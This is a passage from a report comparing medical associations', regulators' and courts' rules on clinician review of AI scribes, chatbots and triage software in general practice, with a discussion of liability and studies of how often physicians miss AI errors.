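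The fact sheet also lists information that a scribe cannot pick up from audio, including the patient's nonverbal cues, readings from medical devices and recent hospital letters. An accurate record of the conversation can therefore still leave out important parts of the consultation. The college suggests using a second screen so that the GP can see the draft next to the patient's record.

Practice owners have separate duties. They need a policy on AI scribes, which could cover which products the practice permits and how staff report errors, and they should consider monitoring the scribe's performance. In a practice with two owners who both see patients, each has the duties of an owner and a clinician. The college acknowledges that checking takes time and may reduce the expected saving, and it advises practices to set time aside. It doesn't estimate how much time they need or suggest how to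 pay for it.

The college's advice on chatbots is less detailed. According to Healthed's *Should GPs be using ChatGPT in clinic?*, GPs should be "extremely careful" and use these tools only as a supplement, never as the sole source for a clinical decision. Dr B arguably complied when she asked about the raised potassium, because she also had the blood result, the note and her own training. But using more than one source did not reveal the missing salt substitute.

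The RACGP released its new accreditation standards, *Standards for general practices 6th edition*, on 26 August 2026. The guidance in them says practices "need to" preserve practitioners' ability to review and override AI outputs. The formal criterion requires a practice that uses AI to assess each use beforehand, monitor it afterwards, and document "processes that support clinical oversight of AI outputs". Under the standards, clinicians "are accountable for care decisions supported by AI tools", and patients and staff need a timely way to challenge an output.

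This criterion has more practical force than an association's policy because an external assessor will eventually be able to ask to see the written process. For now, assessors still use the fifth edition, and the national commission responsible for accreditation has yet to publish the transition arrangements, according to *RACGP releases Standards for general practices, 6th edition* (2026), a notice from EMPHN, a regional health network.

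The standards require a process but let each practice decide what it involves. The guidance uses "could" rather than "need to" when it describes methods. A practice could audit the outcomes of AI recommendations, for example by looking for missed diagnoses if it uses AI for triage. It could also count how often clinicians work with and without AI, or check whether a software update has introduced new risks.

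The college probably didn't prescribe details such as how many test results a GP should sample each month because practice owners had just complained about accreditation requirements. Hoffman's *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards* cites a 2025 survey of 312 practice owners in which 90% thought accreditation had too many unnecessary and burdensome requirements and 84% thought it lacked flexibility. The new edition of the standards has 86 mandatory criteria, 31 fewer than the last.

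But flexibility helps a practice only if it has guidance to adapt. An Australian practice could copy most of the college's fact sheet into its written process for an AI scribe. If it also used a program that sorts test results, it would have only a suggestion to run an audit, and would have to choose the sample, the interval and the person responsible.

### Continental Europe

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) represents national medical associations in Brussels. CPME's *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) mainly covers decision support and places speech-to-text systems in a separate, administrative category. It therefore contains little about scribes, which the WMA treats in its examples as producing clinical content.

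Under the CPME policy, doctors "must retain their autonomy and be responsible for the final decision-making" and "should" be free to disagree with an AI system, or not to use one, without repercussions. These freedoms mostly protect employed doctors, since practice owners have no employer to penalize them. An insurer or a court might still ask an owner why she ignored the software.

CPME also wants national authorities to make clear that responsibility for errors arising from AI lies with the healthcare organisation that adopted it, possibly together with the developer. A doctor "cannot be held liable for the default of the machine" and can show only that she followed the provider's instructions and guidelines. In a hospital, this can be compatible with the doctor's responsibility for the final decision, because she answers for her judgement and the hospital for its choice of product. The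 policy does not address practices with one owner, where the doctor is also the organisation and shifting responsibility to it does little to relieve her.

CPME also assumes a larger employer in its practical proposals. It suggests AI departments "at the hospital level" to identify clinical needs. It wants hospital management, rather than individual doctors, to take responsibility for the fundamental rights assessments that European law requires of some organisations using high-risk AI. It also wants training to take place during working hours, which in a two-doctor practice means seeing fewer patients that day.

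CPME recognises that individual doctors "do not have any spare time" to search for good AI systems, and that nobody has the duty to do it for them. It calls for publicly coordinated centres of knowledge on the strengths and weaknesses of AI products, with universities and hospitals involved. If such a centre published its findings, a family doctor could use them when choosing a tool.

The policy gives the least detail on how doctors should carry out the review. CPME says strategies "need to be put in place" against automation bias but does not describe any. It also says doctors should be able to exercise appropriate oversight "throughout the entire lifecycle" of a system and explain to third parties what it does and why. Although a physician can check an answer about a drug dose against a formulary, she cannot supervise how a company trains its next model and may be unable to explain why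 the current one gave a particular answer.

### Canada and Asia

In Canada, the Alberta Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Resources* takes almost the opposite approach to CPME. The page offers recorded webinars and links to policies and advice, but it sets no rule about oversight. A 55-minute session from June 2024 demonstrates AI tools that work with electronic medical records, and another, from May 2025, is for clinic managers. A small practice can spare a manager for an hour more easily than it can convene a committee. But both sessions are mainly about what AI can do for charting and administration, so a practice could finish them without deciding who checks the results.

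The comparison below does not include the Canadian Medical Association, the German Medical Association or any association in Asia, such as Japan's or Korea's. These associations may still have their own guidance. The German, Japanese and Korean associations belong to the WMA, so its physician-in-the-loop statement is a common reference point for them, but we cannot infer from it what each advises its own members.

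### The guidance side by side

A dash means that the document gives no specific answer. The rows for the WMA and the American AMA summarise the policies already described.

| Body | Who reviews or decides? | Which outputs? | When? | What record? | Who supplies time or money? | Provision for small practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMA | Licensed physician | "All AI outputs", with unclear exceptions | Before use | Link between AI recommendations and final decisions | Organisations provide training | — |
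| AMA (American) | Physician able to do the task without AI | In proportion to harm; all text in a physician's name | At "specified" points, earlier if harm is greater | That AI was involved | Payment policy should cover the cost of AI, with no mention of checking time | Wants affordable tools |
| BMA | — | — | — | — | Health services "must fund" training, time and infrastructure | — |
| GPCE, summarising NHS England | GP | All scribe content | Before the note enters the record | Hazard log and audits of notes | Regional NHS body can help with paperwork | Same help for practices without the skills |
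| RCGP | Clinician | AI recommendations | — | Audit trail within the software | Commissioners provide safety experts | Shared risk assessment and central purchasing |
| Australian Medical Association | "A human", usually a doctor | Clinical decisions | At "specified" points | — | — | Solo doctors also need a risk framework |
| RACGP, scribes | GP who used the scribe | All scribe notes | As soon as possible after the visit | Patient's consent | Practice sets time aside | Written for general practices of any size |
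| RACGP, standards | Clinical team | AI outputs used in care | — | Written oversight process and patient's consent | — | Same criterion for every size |
| CPME | Doctor | Mainly decision support | Throughout the system's life | — | Training in working hours, with no payer named | — |
| Alberta Medical Association | — | — | — | — | Offers recorded webinars | — |

All these bodies except Alberta's, whose page is a list of resources, want human judgement to prevail over the software's. They disagree about whose judgement it has to be. The AMA has the narrowest definition, while under the Australian Medical Association's broadest wording anyone's judgement would qualify. This may be the most important difference in the table for a practice that wants its nurse to approve routine messages.

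The columns on records, money and small practices have the fewest entries. Even the entries that exist often describe support that has been requested but not yet granted. The RCGP depends on suppliers for the audit trail it requests and on commissioners for safety experts, while the BMA depends on the NHS for funding.

Requiring a person to review each output also differs from requiring a person to make the final decision. The WMA, the GPCE summary and the RACGP fact sheet call for review, while CPME and the Australian Medical Association focus on the decision. For a suggested diagnosis, the two requirements are nearly the same, because the doctor has to consider the suggestion in order to decide. They differ for a program that sorts test results. Dr B made the final decision about the potassium, but only after the ranking had delayed the result. The RACGP's optional audit for missed diagnoses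 is the closest any of these bodies comes to a check on that ranking, and the RACGP suggests neither a sample size nor an interval for it.

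## What do licensing bodies, the law and liability rules add?

Medical associations say little about software that ranks or sorts, such as the program that sorts the example practice's test results. The Medical Council of New Zealand, which registers the country's doctors and can restrict or suspend their right to practise, explicitly includes such software in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). The guidance, published in March, covers scribes, AI built into medical devices, and tools that manage clinical inboxes, which are included because an inbox can contain test results.

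If a patient complains about a New Zealand doctor's use of AI, the council can now compare the doctor's conduct with a written standard. Courts can also award damages, and legislatures can set penalties.

### New Zealand's duty to check

Under the guidance, a doctor should check that any AI output is accurate and suits the individual patient before using it for care or adding it to the record, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable". The WMA's rule that a physician must review all outputs has no such limit.

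The limit changes little for the scribe, because a doctor who used to write 20 notes a day can usually read 20. It matters more for the sorting program, because she cannot confirm its ranking in advance without losing the time the program saves. She could argue that working through the list in order and finishing it the same day is as much checking as is practicable.

The council does not say whether a full waiting room makes a check impracticable. A doctor who is running late may well be unable to read every draft note carefully. But an investigation would start from the one note that harmed a patient, and she could have read that note properly in a minute or two. Limiting the duty to practicable checks may therefore protect her less after an error than she expected.

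Under the guidance, doctors should also document the use of AI in the patient's notes when it influences a clinical decision. Dr B would have to record that she consulted the reference tool about the raised potassium, because its answer determined when she repeated the test. She should give her reasons if she does not follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, or if using AI in that situation is outside usual practice.

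Disagreeing with the software can therefore take more writing than agreeing with it, which slightly favours agreement when a doctor is tired. The council limits this effect by asking for reasons only when the consequences are significant, so a doctor doesn't have to explain correcting a misspelt drug name in a draft.

The council uses "should" for checking outputs but "must" for choosing tools. If no employer, institution or professional body has approved or endorsed an AI system, the doctor must take reasonable steps to assure herself that it is safe and suitable. Many small practices are in this position with most of their software. The rule is best read as requiring these steps even if a practice owner formally approves a tool as the head of her own institution, because her approval would add no independent check.

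The guidance does not list them, but it says a doctor should know what a tool is for and understand its main capabilities and limitations, though she need not be an AI expert. She should use it only where she is skilled, trained and competent, and can interpret the output accurately. Like the AMA's definition of a qualified human, this requirement rules out retinal software for a family doctor who cannot read the photographs herself.

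### Britain, Malaysia and the United States

Britain's licensing body, the General Medical Council, gives doctors much less detail. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and says they should apply their professional judgement and the existing standards. It has no rule on when to check an output or what to write down. Its firmest instruction, taken from the council's general standards, is that doctors "must" report incidents in which a medical device, including software, puts someone's safety at risk.

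The General Medical Council also expects anyone who helps create, test or update a technology to remain responsible for that work, whether they are a developer, an employer or a doctor. This gives an employed GP some protection if her employer configured the software badly. A GP who owns the practice and set up the software herself is responsible for both the configuration and the clinical decision.

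The Malaysian Medical Council published a guideline on AI in January 2025. Jamieson (2026) explains in *AI in healthcare* that doctors there should use only AI in which they have "reasonable confidence". A tool must follow clinical guidelines, have evidence for the setting where it is used, explain its decisions and meet regulatory standards, and liability for its use must be clear. Few doctors could be sure that a tool meets the last condition, because lawyers disagree about who is liable when medical AI fails.

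Malaysia treats disagreement with AI differently from New Zealand. A Malaysian doctor who disagrees with the software should explain the disagreement to the patient, and the two should then decide together what to do. The conversation may reveal a fact that the software lacked. If a tool had attributed the raised potassium to the ACE inhibitor alone and Dr B had discussed her doubts with the patient, the salt substitute might have come up.

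In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted guidance on AI in 2024. The federation represents the boards but cannot discipline anyone, so each board decides how far to follow the guidance. Under the guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be able to justify following a recommendation as well as rejecting one, which avoids the imbalance in New Zealand's rule. But this could mean more writing if she records her reasons each time she agrees, in case she is investigated.

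### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight between companies that make high-risk AI systems and "deployers", the people and organisations that use them professionally, including solo doctors.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

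- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt or stop the system.

The maker can build some of these safeguards into the product and specify others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer who has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

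The instructions for use could therefore become the checking procedure that medical associations have not written. If the maker of a skin lesion tool instructs clinicians to examine every lesion themselves before opening the result, a European practice would have a legal duty to follow that instruction. The quality of the procedure would depend on the company, which has a commercial reason to make checking look easy but may also protect itself legally by asking for more checking than clinicians are likely to do.

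Article 26 has no exemption for small practices. In the example practice, the two physicians would assign oversight to themselves or each other. They have the authority, but the Act doesn't specify how much training, in hours, makes someone competent or who pays for it.

The Act's high-risk category also covers fewer tools than a practice might expect. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most software that interprets retinal photographs qualifies, but a scribe that only drafts notes or a general chatbot usually does not. The sorting program's status would depend on what its maker says it is for. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, a trade association, fears legal uncertainty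 over devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, not the practice of medicine, but one of its rules depends on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under a 2016 federal law, certain decision support software is not a medical device, so a company can sell it without FDA review. The software has to meet four conditions:

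1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

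In its latest guidance, from January 2026, the FDA explains what the fourth condition involves. The company should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also flag missing or unusual information about the patient. The FDA also considers urgency, because a clinician who has to act within minutes may not have time for a review. Under the new version, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

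The retinal software fails the first condition, however clearly it shows the basis for its results. A reference tool that shows its sources and reasoning might meet all four. In that case, no regulator has examined the product before it reaches the practice, and the clinician's own review is the main safeguard. But the test requires only that the clinician be able to carry out this review, even if she never does. Dr B can check an answer against its ten citations only if she has time to open them. Even if she read them all, she might find only sound advice about raised potassium, because the error was in the information she had typed in. A prompt to enter details of diet and supplements would have helped her more.

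### Clinician review in California and Texas

Some American states require clinician review by law or exempt practices from other legal duties if a clinician does the review. A California law in effect since January 2025 applies to clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a statement that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The practice can omit both if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

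The example practice's nurse could therefore release a drafted reply without the notice, whereas the AMA's policy requires the physician to do the final review of anything sent in her name. The Californian rule is easier for a small practice to follow, but it does not define "reviewed". It also lets a practice send unreviewed clinical messages if they carry the notice. The notice tells patients to be careful, although few could recognise a wrong dose.

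A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they work within the scope of their licence and review all the records that the AI creates. The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI for diagnosis. A Texas doctor who signs AI-generated records without reading them breaks a statute as well as disregarding professional advice, and she risks a civil penalty and action against her licence.

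Both laws concern text that a clinician can read in full. Neither sets rules for reviewing a ranking, so they would do little about Dr B's delay in reaching the potassium result.

### How an English court would judge the physician

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence in England must prove that the doctor's care fell below the required standard and that this caused the harm. Under a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. The court in a later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

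The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a legal statement on harm from AI in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that existing English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but they may find it persuasive because very few cases have tested the question.

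*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done with the same task in the same situation, and would take regulators' guidelines into account. A doctor who did not understand the tool or properly oversee its outputs could be found negligent. A doctor might also be negligent for not using AI. For example, if a system is good at finding tumours, a radiologist may need a logical reason for working without it.

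If the example patient's potassium kept rising before the repeat test and she collapsed with a dangerous heart rhythm, Dr A would be in a weak position. She heard about the salt substitute, she signed a note that left it out, and the guidance she works under in England requires GPs to validate scribe notes. The patient would still have to prove that a correct note would have prevented the collapse, but she would have a clear argument, because Dr B would have read it and told her to stop using the salt substitute.

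Dr B has a much stronger defence. If a responsible GP with the same note and blood result would also have waited two weeks, she was probably not negligent, even though the advice she followed turned out badly. Clyde & Co expect defendants to make this argument when a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong.

Causation can also be hard to prove. If the patient argued that Dr B should have asked the reference tool a better question, someone would have to show how the tool would have answered. That is difficult because chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and the company may have replaced the model since then.

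Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they chose a particular chatbot, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is far more to write down than the New Zealand council's note that AI influenced the decision. Such records would give a lawyer excellent evidence, but a doctor who looks up ten things a day is unlikely to keep making them.

### The liability sink objection

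A liability sink is a person who bears legal blame for the failure of a system they had no real control over. Medical Protection's June 2026 report, *Closing the AI liability gap*, argues that British law could put doctors in this position. The organisation, part of the Medical Protection Society, helps more than 300,000 doctors and other health professionals with legal claims, so it knows the subject well but also has a financial interest in software companies paying a share.

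Medical Protection says a patient may accuse a doctor of negligence for rejecting an AI recommendation that proves correct, but the doctor is also the obvious person to sue if she follows one that proves wrong. It adds that she has little control over the software and may not understand how it reached its conclusion.

The report illustrates this with an invented case. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system recommends a higher dose based on her blood tests, and her GP agrees. A week later, she is in intensive care after surgery for a bleed in her gut. Medical Protection accepts that the GP is responsible for the prescription but thinks the developer should be liable too.

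The case supports sharing the cost better than it supports the claim that the doctor had no control. The patient had reported diarrhoea and vomiting, which GPs know can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a careful GP could have caught the mistake. The report's other example, in which a radiologist misses a cancer after AI finds nothing abnormal, has the same weakness, because the abnormality was visible on the X-ray. A triage program that puts an urgent patient at the bottom of a list is closer to a true liability sink, since the doctor may have had no reason to look there until it was too late.

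The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds, because *Bolam* protects both a doctor who had good reasons for rejecting a recommendation and one who reasonably followed it. Even so, a doctor who wins a case will have spent years defending it. Medical Protection bases its warning on hypothetical cases because claims take years to emerge, so nobody yet knows how often courts will hold doctors liable for AI errors.

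The doctor is more likely than the developer to face a claim because suing the developer is difficult. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the Act was written for physical goods, and Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* notes that a court has held that software is not a product under it. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, but a chatbot probably would not. If the doctor was careful and the software was wrong, the patient may therefore be unable to recover compensation from either the doctor or the developer.

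Medical Protection wants Britain to follow the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product. The directive lets courts presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law, and Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December. Patients there could then have claims against developers that are unavailable to patients in Britain.

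American patients have had some success against software companies. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a court sided with plaintiffs who argued that a drug-management program had a defective interface. The interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The plaintiffs could still bring a claim against the company even though the physicians had made a mistake. But a misleading interface is easier to prove in court than a flaw in a model that gives good advice most of the time.

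### What the National Commission recommended

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for medical AI. Among the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 77% to 88% of each group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. People with complaints are more likely to answer such calls, but doctors, patients and companies rarely agree this much.

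The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, published on 10 September 2026, makes 44 recommendations and proposes a model of shared responsibility in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. The commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the provider will each supply, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). It also wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress for substandard care.

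Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, welcomed the commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks and should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The omission matters because a contract between a manufacturer and a practice does not give the patient a better claim against the manufacturer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability separately.

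The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This does not change the law for now. A working group that includes the Care Quality Commission, NHS Resolution and the professional regulators will clarify who is responsible for what, and the MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The health department and NHS England will also develop a toolbox to help organisations prepare for AI. Small practices could use it if it includes a version that one manager can complete.

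Until then, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, offers the most practical account. In guidance published alongside the commission's report, it says claims are far more likely to target the treating NHS organisation than the developer. It expects lawyers to ask whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and used it in line with guidance and training, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. It advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, and to document any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation.

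### Why keep the physician answerable?

The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy H-480.939, developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance for it. Any person or organisation that requires physicians to use a system should bear the liability if the requirement prevents physicians from reducing the system's risks. The WMA puts more weight on the physician's final authority.

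There are good arguments for holding the physician responsible. She is often the last person who can stop an error, and the only one who has both met the patient and seen the output. If she were not responsible for a wrong dose she approved, she would have less reason to check it carefully. The patient also needs someone who can explain what happened. Without a responsible clinician, he might have to start by asking a software company in another country that knows nothing about his case.

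The doctor also decides whether to use the tool. If an AI scribe saves her an hour a day, it seems fair that she accept some responsibility for its mistakes in return.

These arguments are strongest when the physician has a realistic chance of noticing the error. Blaming her for a mistake that no competent physician would have caught cannot usefully make her more careful. It may make her avoid a helpful tool or write long notes to protect herself. It also relieves the developer of responsibility, though the developer could have fixed the fault for every practice at once. How often physicians notice AI errors therefore matters to the legal argument as well as the clinical one, and the evidence on this is not reassuring.

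A doctor can also be answerable without paying all the damages. A court could find that Dr A should have read the note and that the scribe's developer should have corrected a known tendency to omit what patients say about their diet. Each could then pay a share. Medical Protection's proposal is compatible with this, because it would add the developer as a defendant without excusing a careless doctor.

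### When the doctor owns the practice

Much of the argument for shared liability assumes that a doctor works for someone else. An employed doctor can say that her hospital chose the software, negotiated the contract and decided how much training to provide. In the example practice, Dr A and Dr B did all of this themselves.

Owners can be liable for other people's mistakes as well as their own. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, so if the nurse carelessly approves a wrong AI-drafted message, the patient can claim against the practice. In an ordinary English partnership, each partner is also liable for wrongs the other commits in the course of the business, so Dr B could have to help pay compensation over the note that Dr A signed.

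A healthcare provider may also have a non-delegable duty, which means it remains liable for a patient's care even if it gives the work to someone else. Clyde & Co say that an NHS trust, the kind of body that runs hospitals, has this duty when it uses diagnostic AI and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. Small providers can have this duty too. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed it to NHS patients treated by self-employed dentists. A court could well reach the same result for a GP practice whose locum relied on the practice's software.

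Pulse reports that NHS guidance on AI scribes suggests organisations limit their exposure through clear contracts with suppliers and consult their legal teams before buying. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree on how to recover money after a claim. The National Commission's Recommendation 28, as summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, also relies on contracts. A practice with two doctors has no legal team, and it usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which may limit what the supplier will pay.

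An English practice can sometimes recover money from a developer even without a suitable contract. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, someone liable for a patient's harm can claim a share of the damages from anyone else liable for the same harm. But the developer must be liable to the patient, which is difficult to establish for standalone software. Reforming product liability to make this easier would therefore help practice owners as well as patients, because owners could share the damages with the developer.

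Insurance determines how much of this an owner pays herself. NHS Resolution runs a state-backed scheme that covers negligence claims from NHS work in English general practice. According to its guidance, cover still applies when staff use AI outside approved processes while treating NHS patients in the course of their employment, so a GP would not automatically have to pay a claim over her unapproved use of ChatGPT herself. The scheme does not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence or investigations by the General Medical Council. For those investigations, doctors usually rely on a body such as Medical Protection.

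Doctors in private practice, and owners in countries without such a scheme, depend on the wording of their own insurance policies. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. An owner can reduce this uncertainty without a lawyer by sending her insurer a list of the practice's AI tools and their uses, and asking for written confirmation that the policy covers them.

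## Does a physician's review catch the AI's mistakes?

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in a hospital system around Baltimore and Washington would catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. Each physician handled 18 simulated portal messages, each with a draft reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

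The errors were factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm a patient. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each one, so one unusually difficult draft doesn't explain the result. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, they must have edited at least a fifth of all the faulty drafts and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the physician caught the error. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

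All of these replies arguably had the "final review" that the AMA requires for text in a physician's name. But the experiment doesn't show that AI made the replies worse, because physicians also make mistakes in their own messages and no comparison group wrote replies from scratch. The participants also didn't know the simulated patients. A family doctor who has treated someone for ten years might notice a wrong drug that a stranger would miss.

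### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

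Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the faulty set. Training did not make these physicians immune to the AI's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, found that cues about the likely accuracy of each answer raised scores by 7.6 points, so the way a tool presents its advice also matters.

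Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with correct advice but did not test how physicians did without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their performance without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

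The experiment closest to a family doctor's consultation is more encouraging. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 Spanish family physicians to each hold 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses. The physicians could name up to three diagnoses at the end. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

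The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and in 29 of those, or 57%, the physician's first diagnosis matched the mistake. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where nobody could see it. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the physician made the same mistake in 19, or 40%. The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance. Even if it is real, automation bias would explain less than a third of the 29 matching errors.

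The rest arose because the same misleading symptoms fooled both the physician and the software. This is a problem for any rule that relies on review, because a second opinion adds little when it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. A physician could pay full attention, form her own view first and still approve the error.

Physicians did 7.7 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases, but 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter. The researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted physicians had done on them, so the easiest group had almost no room for improvement, and the drop there is weak evidence that AI distracts physicians from simple problems. The overall benefit also calls for some caution, because the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, though they would in practice, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the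 assistant.

### What scribes leave out

Draper, Cox and Lamb-Riddell compared seven commercial AI scribes in 2025, using recordings of eight standardised consultations. They checked each note against a human-validated transcript, and doctors rated the severity of the errors. All seven products produced errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of them, with a median of one to six per consultation depending on the product. False statements were rarer but more often clinically serious.

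With a median of one omission per consultation, the example practice's 40 daily notes would contain about 40 omissions, or perhaps 240 with the worst product. Many would be harmless, because a summary should leave things out. The physician therefore has to decide which missing facts matter, which takes more thought than just checking the note for differences from the conversation. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) advises clinicians to check particularly for missing medications and psychosocial details, and for plausible-sounding additions. Even with this advice, the salt substitute in the example would be easy to miss, because it is a food, though it acts on the body like a medicine.

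Draper and colleagues measured the errors in the drafts, but not how many a doctor would catch before signing. Surveys can't measure this either, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs in August 2025, 32% of the 141 scribe users said errors occurred often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant to critical implications.

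Figures from pilot projects have the same problem. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* reports that a scribe used in 55 British practices, across more than 30,000 consultations, was wrong roughly one time in ten. That is hard to reconcile with a median of at least one omission per consultation. The pilot may have used a narrower definition of an error, or the doctors may have noticed only some of them. The article also raises the question of whether an error should count if the doctor corrects it. Counting corrected and uncorrected errors separately would help a practice judge how much work the scribe creates and how much risk remains.

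If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, as assumed earlier, the example practice would sign about ten such notes a year out of roughly 10,000. If its physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, as in the message experiment, about seven would stay in the records. Physicians should catch a larger share of errors in notes, because they took part in the conversations, but how much larger is unknown. That is probably the most important missing number for a practice that uses a scribe.

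### Why attentive readers miss errors

A physician who replies to a patient from a draft sees an answer before she has formed her own, so she asks whether anything looks wrong instead of the broader question of what the patient needs to know. This is a form of anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgements towards it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes two related habits: people struggle to think beyond a plausible solution once they have seen it, and they examine a claim less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect. If Dr A already thought of the visit as a routine blood pressure check, a draft that described one would have seemed complete.

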